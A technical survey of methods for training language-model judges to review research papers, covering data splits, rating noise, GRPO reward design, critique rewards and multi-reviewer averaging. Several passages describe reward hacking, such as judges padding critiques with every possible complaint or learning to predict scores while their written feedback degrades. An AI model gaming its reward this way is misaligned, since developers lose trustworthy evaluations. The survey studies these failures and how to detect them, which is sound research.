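Zhu and colleagues trained with a window of 40,000 tokens and randomly truncated anything longer. Papers in DeepReview-13K average 10,178 tokens, so a typical paper and the longest kind of output fit together easily. For papers that don't fit, truncation causes the same problem as removing appendices, since the target may discuss a table that was cut. If truncation removes the end of the target, the model also gets no practice at finishing with a verdict. Unusable verdicts were a common failure among the fine-tuned judges in Long-form RewardBench.

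### Holding out later papers

A judge needs to be tested on papers outside its training set, preferably ones written after its training data ends. The base model's pretraining data may include older papers and their public reviews. Research topics and reviewing standards also change, so a judge can do better on papers from its training year than on the next year's drafts.

None of the three recipes fully meets this standard. Weng and colleagues split a single year's papers into training and test sets, and Zhu and colleagues tested on a random 10% of theirs. Idahl and Ahmadi came closer by testing on 400 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025, the newest conferences in their data, but a strict test would also keep all other papers from those conferences out of the training set. Weng and colleagues warn that CycleReviewer's knowledge ends around the start of 2024, so it may misjudge the novelty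 of later work.

The training and test data also have to be split by paper. A random split of individual reviews can put reviews of the same paper in both sets. Resubmissions cause a similar leak even with a split by date, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference with few changes. Searching for near-duplicate titles and abstracts would catch many of these resubmissions.

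### Ratings from after the discussion

Public ICLR ratings include changes made during the discussion, but the review text usually describes the paper as the reviewer first read it. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper a 3 because the appendix contradicts the abstract. The authors correct the abstract, and the reviewer raises the rating to 6 without rewriting the review. A judge trained on the public record then learns to give a 6 to a paper with such a contradiction.

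Rating changes are large when they happen. Kargaran and colleagues found that the ICLR 2025 ratings that rose went from an average of 4.64 to 6.34, from below the acceptance threshold to above it. These changes are concentrated in particular papers. Of the papers with at least one increase and a higher average as a result, 56% were accepted, compared with 8% of papers whose average stayed the same.

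The mismatch can also distort tests. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that the overall score changed after the rebuttal in 29.7% of the reviews it covers. When four models predicted scores from the review text, three appeared more accurate against the later scores than against the original ones. Qwen3.5-27B was the best model on the original scores, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B overtook it on the later ones. This may be because models tend to predict scores that are too high, and the later scores are higher.

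Reviewers also influence one another. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) finds that two ratings of the same ICLR 2025 paper had a correlation of 0.15 before the discussion and 0.33 afterwards, excluding withdrawn papers. Reviewers whose first ratings were below the others' were especially likely to raise them. Final ratings therefore overstate how much reviewers agreed independently.

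Su and colleagues left the final ratings out of their dataset because they considered the ratings "logically decoupled from the initial critique". This avoids training the judge on misleading labels, but a judge that produces no score can't directly give a writer a numerical reward.

First-round ratings are a better solution where they exist. The Re² dataset records score changes, so a builder can match each review with the rating its writer first gave. First-round ratings also suit the intended use, since a newly generated draft has no rebuttal. Final ratings can be better informed, because replies sometimes clear up a reviewer's misunderstanding. A builder who prefers them should at least give the model the revised paper and the discussion, so that the input contains the reasons for the change.

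### Imitating generic remarks

Su and colleagues criticise supervised fine-tuning for copying reviewers' superficial style along with their biases. This may happen because learning to predict "The novelty is limited", which fits thousands of papers, lowers the training loss on many examples, while learning to find the contradictory table in one paper's appendix lowers it on only one.

For example, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge listed four weaknesses in a paper on video generation. For one, it named a specific competing method that the paper should have included in its comparisons. For two others, it wrote that the paper lacked a detailed discussion of its limitations and of its potential applications, which a reviewer could write about almost any paper.

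Author replies can help identify more useful review comments. *RbtAct* (2026) matches about 75,000 review points from ICLR 2024 with the passages that answer them, and labels each point by whether it led to a revision, a specific plan or only a defence. *ActReview* (2026) rewrites each matched criticism and reply as a diagnosis with a suggested revision, then attaches the relevant passages of the paper. A comment that leads to a concrete change is probably specific enough to act on, but it may still be wrong, because authors also make changes just to satisfy a reviewer.

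Even imperfect imitation of human reviews can be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning. *ReviewRL* (2025) found that its model's ratings collapsed to around 6 without initial fine-tuning, so training began with two epochs of fine-tuning on data derived from DeepReview-13K. Su and colleagues skipped fine-tuning because they wanted their model to search the literature as it reviewed, and human reviews don't include a record of the reviewer's searches for the model to imitate.

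### Training on machine-written reviews

Some recent conference reviews were partly written by language models, and datasets like DeepReview-13K include machine-written text by design. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested how such text affects a judge trained on it.

The first judge was Llama 3.1 8B, trained on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023. It then reviewed papers from ICLR 2024. Four successors started from this judge and were each trained on 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were machine-written. The number of reviews, the filters and the training settings were the same for all four. Each successor reviewed the same 2,000 held-out papers.

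Ho and colleagues measured the variety of ratings by their entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of reviews giving rating $k$. To measure the variety of the text, they converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated the average distance between three reviews of the same paper, and how widely reviews of different papers were spread:

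| Machine-written share | Rating entropy | Same-paper diversity | Spread across papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.31 | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 2.14 | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 66% | Below 2.31 | 0.147 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 2.18 | 0.142 | 0.579 |

An entropy of 2.31 corresponds to about 5.0 equally common ratings, and 2.18 to about 4.5. The ratings narrowed most when only a third of the reviews were machine-written, but reviews of the same paper became steadily more alike as the machine-written share rose.

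The judge's performance worsened most on low ratings. When an official reviewer had given a paper a 3, the share of the judge's reviews that rated it 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% in the 0% condition to 68.5% in the 100% condition. This is a serious fault in a reward model because the model would penalize a writer less for producing a weak paper. Overall accuracy would barely reveal the fault, since the judge's rating matched at least one official reviewer's rating for 74.6% of papers in the 0% condition and 72.5% in the 100% condition.

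A second round of training made the narrowing worse. Ho and colleagues compared judges whose predecessor had trained on 33% machine-written reviews with judges whose predecessor had trained on none. When both groups then trained only on machine-written reviews, same-paper diversity was 7.9% lower in the group with earlier exposure. Diversity was almost identical when both trained only on official reviews instead, so fresh official reviews seem to undo much of the damage.

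These experiments used one small model, and the distance between reviews may partly reflect style. The official reviews may also contain undetected machine-written text. DeepReview-13K keeps the human scores but uses real reviews rewritten by stronger models, so these results don't apply to it directly. They are still a good reason to check whether a judge trained on rewritten reviews still gives low scores.

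Ho and colleagues also tried to repair the fully machine-trained judge without retraining it, using a technique called activation steering. For 500 papers, they ran an official review and one of the judge's reviews through the model and recorded the difference between its internal states. They averaged these differences and added a quarter of the result to the model's last layer while it wrote new reviews.

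The repair raised rating entropy from 2.184 to 2.201, about 13% of what had been lost, and restored about a fifth of the lost spread across papers. Diversity among reviews of the same paper fell further, from 0.142 to 0.132, perhaps because the method pushes every review in the same direction.

They then built a practical judge, TrustReviewer, from 112,743 official ICLR reviews written between 2018 and 2025. They removed follow-up comments, reviews under 600 characters, highly repetitive text and reviews that didn't fit their year's review form. Each prompt includes the review form for the submission year, so the model can learn from years with different rating scales.

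TrustReviewer's rating matched at least one official reviewer's for 73.9% of papers, and steering raised this to 75.4%. OpenReviewer, which has the same base model, reached 73.1%, though it may have trained on some of the test papers. Steering also raised the entropy of TrustReviewer's ratings from 2.13 to 2.18, compared with 2.38 for official reviews. But it lowered the diversity of TrustReviewer's reviews of the same paper from 0.152 to 0.148, compared with 0.170 for OpenReviewer.

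## Rewarding the critique as well as the score

Supervised fine-tuning gives the verdict almost no weight, but reinforcement learning can reward the verdict alone. The judge writes several reviews of the same paper, a program compares each rating with the human one, and training makes the reviews whose ratings are closer to it more likely. This needs no example reviews, so it also works on the many datasets that contain only ratings or preferences. However, a reward based only on the rating doesn't constrain the critique.

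### One update, step by step

Most of the judges below learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each output with others for the same input. Suppose a judge samples four reviews of a paper whose human ratings average 5.5, and the reviews give it 3, 5, 6 and 8. Let the reward be minus the absolute error, $r_i = -|s_i - 5.5|$. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

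$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The mean reward here is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 1, which gives:

| Rating | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 6 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 8 | −2.5 | −1 |

Every token in a review gets that review's advantage. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the second and third reviews and lowers it for the first and fourth. For each token, it tries to maximise

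$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the judge sampled it. The clipping removes the benefit of moving $\rho$ more than $\epsilon$ away from 1 in a single round. The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the judge drifts away from a reference model, usually the one it started as.

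The reviews that gave a 5 and a 6 earn the same advantage, even if one points out a contradiction between the abstract and the appendix and the other consists of stock phrases. If the four ratings had been 5, 5, 6 and 6, all the rewards would be equal and the judge would learn nothing from the paper. With the same ratings but a human mean of 5.4, the errors would be 0.4 and 0.6, and dividing by the standard deviation would turn that gap of 0.2 into advantages of +1 and −1, as large as those in the table. Reviewers of the same paper differ by far more than 0.2, so the judge would be learning from noise.

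A judge can also earn a decent reward by rating every paper between 5 and 6, because a large share of the papers in the *ReviewRL* data have a mean rating in that range. The developers removed some of these papers from the training set and repeated papers with extreme ratings. This helped, but the initial fine-tuning was still needed.

### A right verdict after a wrong critique

Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts does improve its verdicts. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) gave a judge 1 point for picking the preferred answer and nothing for picking the other. They subtracted half a point for malformed output and added a term for estimating how much better the preferred answer was. Their experiment covers a case that the LitBench story test did not, in which training rewards the reasoning for reaching the right verdict.

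With Qwen2.5-7B and one set of preference data, their judge scored 85.3% on RewardBench. The same model scored 83.5% when they fine-tuned it to give only a verdict, and 79.8% when they fine-tuned it on correct reasoning. So written reasoning helped a little on short answers once training rewarded its results, although the 85.3% came from the better of two training methods. Longer reasoning wasn't reliably more accurate.

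A correct verdict doesn't show that the critique was sound. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human-written ones in cases where the judge had picked the right answer. The judge's critique was flawed in 26% of these cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts. Correct answers to mathematics problems rarely came with flawed reasoning, because few wrong derivations end in the right number, whereas a judge choosing between two answers can be right by guessing.

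"Flawed" here means the critique shared too few main arguments with the human one. The figures may be too high, because a judge can find a real fault that the person missed. This would be a bigger problem with papers, where two accurate critiques may have almost no points in common. Even if the figures are too high, a verdict-only reward gives a bad critique followed by a right verdict the same positive advantage as a good one, so training makes both more likely.

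### How score-only training damaged essay feedback

The most direct evidence comes from student essays. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write feedback on an essay and then score it. They used a standard set of about 13,000 essays on eight topics, with average lengths per topic of 150 to 650 words. The basic reward was the negative of the score error, scaled to the topic's range of scores.

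To measure the feedback, they wrote a checklist of 166 yes/no items covering coverage, evidence, faithfulness to the essay and safety. A language model answers the items, and the feedback's quality is the share of items it passes. On 136 pairs of similar-length feedback, the checklist's ranking matched the experts' preference 92% of the time. When the same language model compared the two pieces of feedback directly, it matched the experts 79% of the time.

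Jin and colleagues tracked both scores and feedback on one topic during score-only training. Agreement with human scores rose from 0.05 to above 0.83 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that penalizes large errors more than small ones, with 0 as chance level and 1 as perfect agreement. Feedback quality rose from 0.640 to 0.702 and then fell to 0.433. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model first used the feedback as a reasoning step and later learned to predict the score directly from the essay, so the reward no longer depended on the feedback's content. They had also set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing kept the feedback close to the original model's. A penalty might have slowed the decline.

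The results across all eight topics show the same damage:

| Training | Agreement with human scores | Feedback quality | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 0.618 | 382 |
| Score reward only | 0.802 | 0.446 | 380 |
| Score and feedback rewards | 0.803 | 0.679 | 367 |

Human evaluators preferred the untrained model's feedback to the score-only model's in 89% of pairs. They preferred feedback from the model trained with both rewards to the score-only model's in 96% of pairs, and to the untrained model's in 65%. The evaluators were two engineers who divided the pairs between them, so the percentages reflect only their preferences, but both margins over the score-only model are very large.

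Adding the feedback reward fixed the feedback but barely changed scoring accuracy. On this evidence, developers who need only the score have no reason to train for better feedback. Scoring accuracy is also not a reliable sign of feedback quality, which matters to developers who want reviews that people can use.

Applying the checklist at every training step would have taken an estimated 959 hours. Jin and colleagues instead checked the feedback every 30 steps and rewarded it only while its average quality was below 0.83. The feedback reward was active for 290 of 6,075 steps, and training took 156 hours.

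### Writing the criteria first

Some methods keep the verdict reward but change what the judge has to write before the verdict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek developed one such method, self-principled critique tuning, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. For each question, the judge writes the principles it will apply, critiques the responses against them and scores each response from 1 to 10.

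In the first of two training phases, a model sampled judgements, and the researchers fine-tuned on the correct ones after removing questions that the model always got right. For questions it struggled with, they could add the right answer to the prompt. This produced more correct verdicts, but the model took shortcuts in some of the critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

The second phase uses GRPO with a reward of +1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. A tie for first place counts as a failure, so the training discourages the tied scores that hurt pointwise judges on Long-form RewardBench. Liu and colleagues used a stronger KL penalty, rather than a separate reward, to keep the formatting correct.

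A 27-billion-parameter judge improved modestly, averaging 68.8 on a group of reward-model benchmarks after the first phase and 69.9 after the second. It reached 67.5 without principles. A version that skipped fine-tuning on sampled judgements improved more from reinforcement learning, from 66.1 to 68.7, but finished lower. The trained judge gains more from sampling many judgements and voting over them.

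Principles help only if they are good. In a preliminary test on hard chat pairs, an untrained Gemma model scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, filtered to keep only those that had led to the right verdict. On a second test, which covered instruction following, the model's own principles did not improve its score. The filter used the correct answers to the test items, so some of the remaining principles may have pointed to the answer.

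A judge that writes its criteria after reading a response may hold two responses to different standards. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, avoid this by having the judge write criteria from the question alone and apply them to every response. They first tested the idea on Qwen3-Max without training it further. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, which has six responses per question, was 79.8% with no explicit criteria, 81.5% with criteria written separately for each response and 83.0% with shared criteria.

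They then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge with separate rewards for the criteria and the evaluations. For each question, the judge writes four sets of criteria. Under each set, it evaluates the preferred response twice and the rejected one twice. Suppose one set leads to scores of 7 and 8 for the preferred response, and 6 and 7.5 for the rejected one. The preferred response scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave the preferred response an 8 gets a reward of 1 because 8 is higher than both rejected scores, and the one that gave it a 7 gets 0.5 because 7 is higher than only the 6.

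This design gets more than a single right-or-wrong signal from each preference label. With only about 5,700 training pairs, the judge averaged 77.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring responses one at a time. Sampling several sets of criteria improved accuracy, which was 72.7% when Hu and colleagues trained with one set and four evaluations of each response.

For papers, the shared criteria could come from a conference's review form, so that the judge would hold every draft to the same standard. General criteria can include comparing the abstract with the results, but the judge still has to find the contradictory table itself, and neither method checks whether it has. Both methods base rewards entirely on scores, so a judge can write sensible criteria, misapply them and still earn full reward.

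### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

Wang and colleagues tried to reward the critique directly, which required an automatic way to recognise a good one. They tested several methods on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a critique was sound, its answer matched the label 73% of the time. They also had it extract the main arguments from the critique and from a human critique of the same answers, then measured the overlap. This method matched the label 92% of the time. For the cheaper GPT-5-mini, the figures were 49% and 86%.

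The overlap measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's points that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's points that the judge made. Rewarding recall alone tended to cause reward hacking, meaning the judge found ways to earn reward without improving. A judge could, for example, raise recall by listing every possible complaint.

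The full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid,} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,} \\ 1 + \lambda\,b & \text{if the verdict is right,} \end{cases}$$

where $b$ is 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A good critique earns nothing if the verdict is wrong. When Wang and colleagues dropped this condition, accuracy fell and the critiques stopped improving late in training.

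Few preference datasets include human critiques. Giving the bonus only on examples that had them worked worse than giving no bonus. Wang and colleagues instead trained a second reward model to predict the bonus for the remaining data, and kept updating it during training. Without these updates, its predictions became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

The critique reward raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores beside it.) The writing changed much more. On one validation set, the judge trained only on verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, and often chose words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". The judge trained with the critique reward used 4,436, and more often wrote "incorrect" and "unusable". Verdict-only training may therefore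 make judges more prone to the generic remarks they already pick up from human reviews.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, break the comparison into individual points. A rubric generator, which they first train on human critiques, lists the points that a good critique should make. A verifier then marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. If $m$ points match, $u$ are missing and $e$ are wrong, the critique earns

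$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

Three matches and two omissions give a result of 0.75. Three matches, one omission and one error give 0.67, because an error lowers the result more than an omission does. As in Wang and colleagues' method, this bonus counts only when the verdict is right. The GRPO step leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stay small.

EnGRICH also uses the marked rubric when all the sampled judgements reach the wrong verdict. Their rewards are then equal, so the judge learns nothing from them. EnGRICH has the judge revise one of them using the rubric's list of missing and misstated points. The prompt doesn't reveal the right verdict or even that the first one was wrong, which should reduce the shortcuts that DeepSeek's hints encouraged. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed judgement in the group.

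Li and colleagues trained on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. They also ran their own version of Wang and colleagues' method on the same data:

| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Fine-tuning on human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
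| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, the simpler reward for similarity hardly affected accuracy. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, but the result still makes Wang and colleagues' 2-point gain look fragile. EnGRICH's advantage has more support. Removing its critique reward lowered the Gemma judge's average by about 2 points and raised the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques from 17% to 26%.

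On the story benchmark LitBench, the Gemma judge scored 67.0% before training, 63.8% after fine-tuning on human critiques, 66.7% after verdict-only reinforcement learning and 69.6% with EnGRICH. CE-RM's smaller judge scored 57.4%. Rewarding the content of the reasoning seems to improve judgments of stories, even though imitating human critiques makes them worse. But 69.6% is well below the 78% that Fein and colleagues reported for a classifier trained on many more story pairs.

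### Combining rewards for whole papers

Review-writing judges for papers mostly add several imperfect rewards together. ReviewRL gives equal weight to two. The first rewards the rating with a bell curve centred on the human mean,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the human mean and $\hat{s}$ the judge's rating, and subtracts points for missing sections. With $\sigma = 1$ and a human mean of 5.5, a rating of 5 or 6 earns 0.88, an 8 earns 0.04 and a 10 earns almost nothing. The curve barely distinguishes a bad rating from a terrible one, so it gives a badly mistaken judge little direction.

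The second reward is 1 if a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model prefers the judge's review to a reference review, and 0 otherwise. The references are meta-reviews from DeepReview-13K and machine-written summaries of human reviews. Because the two rewards are added, a review can earn a total of 0.5 if its rating is perfect but it loses the comparison, or if its rating is far off but it wins.

Wang and colleagues' rule would give the second of those reviews no reward. That is sensible when the labels are reliable, but a paper's mean rating usually comes from a few reviewers who disagree. A judge may describe a paper's faults accurately and still weigh them differently from those reviewers. Adding the rewards therefore seems better for papers, if the model comparing the reviews can recognise a sound critique.

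ReviewRL's 7-billion-parameter judge trained for only 15 updates, which took 48 hours. On 472 papers from ICLR 2025, its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.335 after fine-tuning to 0.634 after reinforcement learning. Its mean squared error fell less, from 2.83 to 2.59, so the judge improved much more at ordering papers than at matching their ratings. The test papers were spread roughly evenly over the rating scale, which makes them easier to rank than a normal batch of submissions.

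A Llama model also graded the reviews from 1 to 5. The grade for analytical depth rose from 3.99 to 4.18 after training with both rewards and was 3.96 with the rating reward alone. Score-only training therefore left the reviews about as good as before, but ruined the essay feedback. Training length may explain the difference, because the essay judge trained for thousands of steps.

*ProReviewer* (2026) also rewards content and rating accuracy, and adds a completeness score for reviews that have a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score. An empty template could meet all four conditions, so the completeness score is useful only against malformed output.

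*REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) leaves out the rating and rewards an 8-billion-parameter model for nine aspects of a review, including criticism, praise, suggestions and discussion of methods. Two further rewards encourage the model to use material that a text-only judge would lack: Claude Sonnet 4's descriptions of the figures in the paper under review, and a report on that paper's novelty produced by a literature search. Each of these two rewards is the share of relevant review sentences that agree with the material.

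A ratio like this is easy to exploit. One safe sentence about a figure gets the full point, while ten detailed sentences with one disagreement get 0.9. The reward also penalises a reviewer who correctly disputes the novelty report. During training, criticism tended to fall as agreement with the report rose. The classifiers that detect agreement are mediocre, with F1 scores of 0.69 for figures and 0.66 for novelty. REM-CTX had the highest total quality among the systems tested, including several built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was trained to maximise the same measures that make up that total.

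### Checking citations and gathering evidence

Some parts of a critique are easier to verify than its overall quality. InternReviewer, the judge from Su and colleagues, searches a local index of 593,092 computer science papers while it writes. Its training reward has four parts:

- A separate model measures how closely the review matches a human one in meaning.
- The review gets credit for having all its required sections and for being between 2,000 and 10,000 characters long.
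- The judge earns 1 point for a moderate number of searches and loses points for too few or too many.
- The references must match the citations in the text, and a program looks up every reference in the log of search results. A single reference that the judge didn't retrieve brings a penalty of 1 point.

The citation check worked well. Grounding rose from −0.82 for the base model to 0.86, on a scale that appears to run from −1 to 1. If every review scored either −1 or 1, the share of reviews with fully retrieved references would have risen from about 9% to 93%. With the same search tool, GPT-5.2 scored −0.46 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.78. Su and colleagues call this measure "hallucination", but a real paper cited from memory also fails the check. The check also doesn't test whether a cited paper supports the claim attached to it.

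The results for matching human reviews are less clear. InternReviewer beat GPT-5.2 on the similarity model that supplied its training reward, but on a second similarity model not used in training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 and InternReviewer 0.90. InternReviewer still beat its base model, which scored 0.79, so its improvement wasn't limited to the similarity model it was trained on. Rewarding similarity to a single human review also gives no credit for correct criticisms that the human reviewer didn't make.

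In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called OpenRM to look up evidence before choosing between two long answers. The judge gets a reward when its verdict is right, plus a bonus if it also chose suitable tools. To make training pairs without human labels, they had a language model answer each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without, and labelled the answer written with the document as the better one. This produced 27,000 pairs, with answers averaging about 580 tokens.

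The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 91.3% on test questions made the same way. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 58.3% from its own knowledge and 63.2% with tools. A similar open judge without tools improved from 54.2% to 68.0% when the researchers trained it further on the same pairs, so the training data account for some of the 7-billion-parameter judge's advantage.

The labels are questionable, however. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the labelled winner on only 33% of the medical questions, well below chance, so it usually preferred the answer written without the document. Fluent errors may have misled it, or the label may often be wrong. On two established benchmarks, the trained judge averaged 78.5%, almost the same as the 78.1% of a judge without tools. Looking things up should help a reviewer assess novelty, but these experiments don't test that.

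### What to monitor during training

Rating accuracy can keep improving while the critiques get worse, so a developer needs to track the critiques separately. A simple test for contradictions is to give another model the critique without the paper and have it guess the rating. If its guesses get further from the judge's ratings during training, the ratings increasingly depend on something the critique doesn't mention. Reading the worst mismatches will show whether the judge is listing fatal flaws and then recommending acceptance.

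Shrinking critiques are an obvious warning sign, but quality can also fall while length holds steady. The essay feedback lost more than a quarter of its quality score while its average length changed by two words. It is more useful to count the comments that refer to a particular table, number or passage, and to check whether reviews of different papers are starting to sound alike. The range of words in the critiques is also easy to measure, and Wang and colleagues' verdict-only judge used a much narrower vocabulary than the one with a critique reward. The model that grades these samples should differ from the one that supplies the reward. Jin and colleagues, for example, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro in training and GPT-6 Astra for the final comparison.

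Invented evidence needs a separate check. A program can look up each reference in the search log, as InternReviewer's does, and search the paper for every quotation and figure that the review attributes to it. If a review says that accuracy falls from 71% to 58%, both numbers should appear in the text the judge received. Jin and colleagues' best model had trouble quoting essays accurately even though its reward included faithfulness, and a judge has many more chances to misquote a 28,000-token paper.

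## Simulating several reviewers and merging their verdicts

Conferences assign several reviewers to each paper because any one of them may overlook a flaw. A judge model can likewise catch a problem in one run and miss it in the next, so developers often have it write several reviews and merge the scores.

Developers can get the extra reviews in three ways. The judge can write them one after another in a single output, as CycleReviewer does. It can start afresh several times, with random sampling making each review different. Or developers can change the reviewer, by giving a model a new persona for each review or by using several models. The most important consideration in choosing between these is how many mistakes the reviews share, because merging can't remove a mistake they all make.

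### One output, harshest reviewer first

CycleReviewer writes its reviews in order from the lowest rating to the highest, followed by a senior reviewer's summary and decision. Weng and colleagues chose this order so that the reviews would range from critical to favourable. The reward is the mean of the ratings already written, so the senior reviewer can't change it. Even if the senior reviewer calls a contradiction fatal and rejects the paper, the reward stays the same.

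The judge writes each review with all the earlier ones in its input. In the notation of the first section, the probability of a whole panel is

$$p(c_1,s_1,\dots,c_n,s_n \mid d)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(c_i,s_i \mid d,\,c_{<i},\,s_{<i}),$$

where $c_{<i}$ and $s_{<i}$ are the critiques and scores before review $i$. A later reviewer can avoid repeating a point, but can also copy a false one. The order restricts the scores too. If the first reviewer gives a 6, the pattern in the training data leaves only 6, 8 and 10 for the others, so a first review that misses a serious flaw pulls up the whole panel. A developer also can't save time by stopping after one review, because the first rating is a prediction of the lowest rating the paper will get.

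Sorting doesn't have to distort the mean, since a set of ratings has the same mean in any order. It does make the spread hard to interpret. These are CycleReviewer's average lowest and highest ratings for four groups of papers:

| Papers | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at conferences | 3.91 | 6.98 | 3.07 |
| Preprints | 3.24 | 6.62 | 3.38 |
| Written by CycleResearcher (12B) | 3.47 | 6.75 | 3.28 |
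| Written by AI Scientist, an earlier automated system | 2.20 | 5.70 | 3.50 |

The gap is between 3 and 3.5 points for every group, although the groups' mean scores differ by well over a point. Some gap is bound to appear when the format puts a harsh reviewer first and a kind one last.

Weng and colleagues compared CycleReviewer's ratings with human ones and found similar distributions. The lowest ratings cluster around 3, 5 and 6 for both, and the highest around 6 and 8. They conclude that CycleReviewer doesn't just give every paper a middling score, which seems right. But a judge could match these distributions by giving every paper a typical human spread of ratings, regardless of how much human reviewers disagreed about it. A better test would check whether CycleReviewer's ratings differ most on the papers where human reviewers disagreed most.

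### From one reviewer to six

DeepReviewer also simulates its reviewers in a single output, and in standard mode the user can choose how many. Zhu and colleagues tried every number from one to six. As they added reviewers, accept/reject accuracy rose fairly consistently, and the squared errors of the overall rating and the soundness score fell fairly consistently. Rank correlations improved less, and accuracy at picking the better of two papers improved least.

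Averaging should produce this pattern. Expected squared error is the square of the judge's bias plus the variance of its scores, so steadier scores reduce it. Ranking improves only if the extra reviews put the papers in a better order.

Results generally improved with more reviewers, but they fluctuated from one reviewer count to the next, especially away from four. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training data in which about four reviewers was the norm. With six, the judge has to produce a kind of output it rarely saw in training, so the test can't separate the benefit of extra opinions from the harm of an unfamiliar format. A developer who wants eight opinions would probably do better to run a four-reviewer panel twice.

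### Sampling one judge many times

Running each reviewer separately keeps later reviewers from copying earlier ones. Liu and colleagues tested separate runs with their judge, which writes its own principles before critiquing a set of answers. They sampled up to 32 judgements per question and added up each answer's scores. Each judgement scores an answer from 1 to 10, so 32 of them give a total between 32 and 320, which makes ties much rarer. They also shuffled the answers before each sample so that a preference for whichever answer came first would tend to cancel out.

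Some of the sampled critiques were bad, and plain voting counts those as much as the good ones. So Liu and colleagues trained a second model, a classifier reward model, to predict whether a judgement had reached the right verdict. It scores all the sampled judgements, and only the better half count towards the total. Average scores on their group of reward-model benchmarks were:

| Judgements sampled | All counted | Better half counted |
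|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | Not applicable |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The judge scored 69.9 in a single run without random sampling, so the gain over ordinary use is smaller than the first row suggests. Counting only the judgement that the filter rated highest out of 32 gave 71.5, slightly more than counting all 32, so selecting good critiques helped at least as much as collecting more of them.

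The benefit also depended on the judge. Eight samples added 2.7 points for the fully trained judge, 0.6 for an ordinary prompted one, and only 0.3 for a version of Ankner and colleagues' hybrid judge. The hybrid judge's critiques varied a lot from sample to sample, but the scores from its numerical layer barely changed, which is some of the more direct evidence that a judge's score may not depend much on its critique.

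Going from 8 samples to 32 added just 0.4 points, and the score levelled off around 71. A vote of 32 would remove most random errors, so the judge must repeat many of the same errors across samples. Faulty benchmark labels probably account for some of the other lost points. All of these tests used short answers, and nobody has shown that voting levels off at the same point for papers.

### What shared errors do to an average

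Let $v$ be the variance of one reviewer's error across papers, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two reviewers' errors on the same paper. The variance of the mean of $n$ errors contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho v$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{nv+n(n-1)\rho v}{n^2}=\frac{v\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}{n}.$$

The table gives the share of the original variance that remains:

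| Reviewers | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 47.5% | 77.5% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 32.2% | 70.9% |

As $n$ grows, the remaining share falls toward $\rho$ but never below it. At a correlation of 0.7, four simulated reviewers are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and 32 are equivalent to about 1.4.

Separate samples from one judge have correlated errors ($\rho>0$) even though the random draws are independent, because every sample comes from the same model reading the same paper. If the model overrates a paper because its topic is fashionable, it will do so in nearly every run. Averaging removes only the part of the error that changes between runs.

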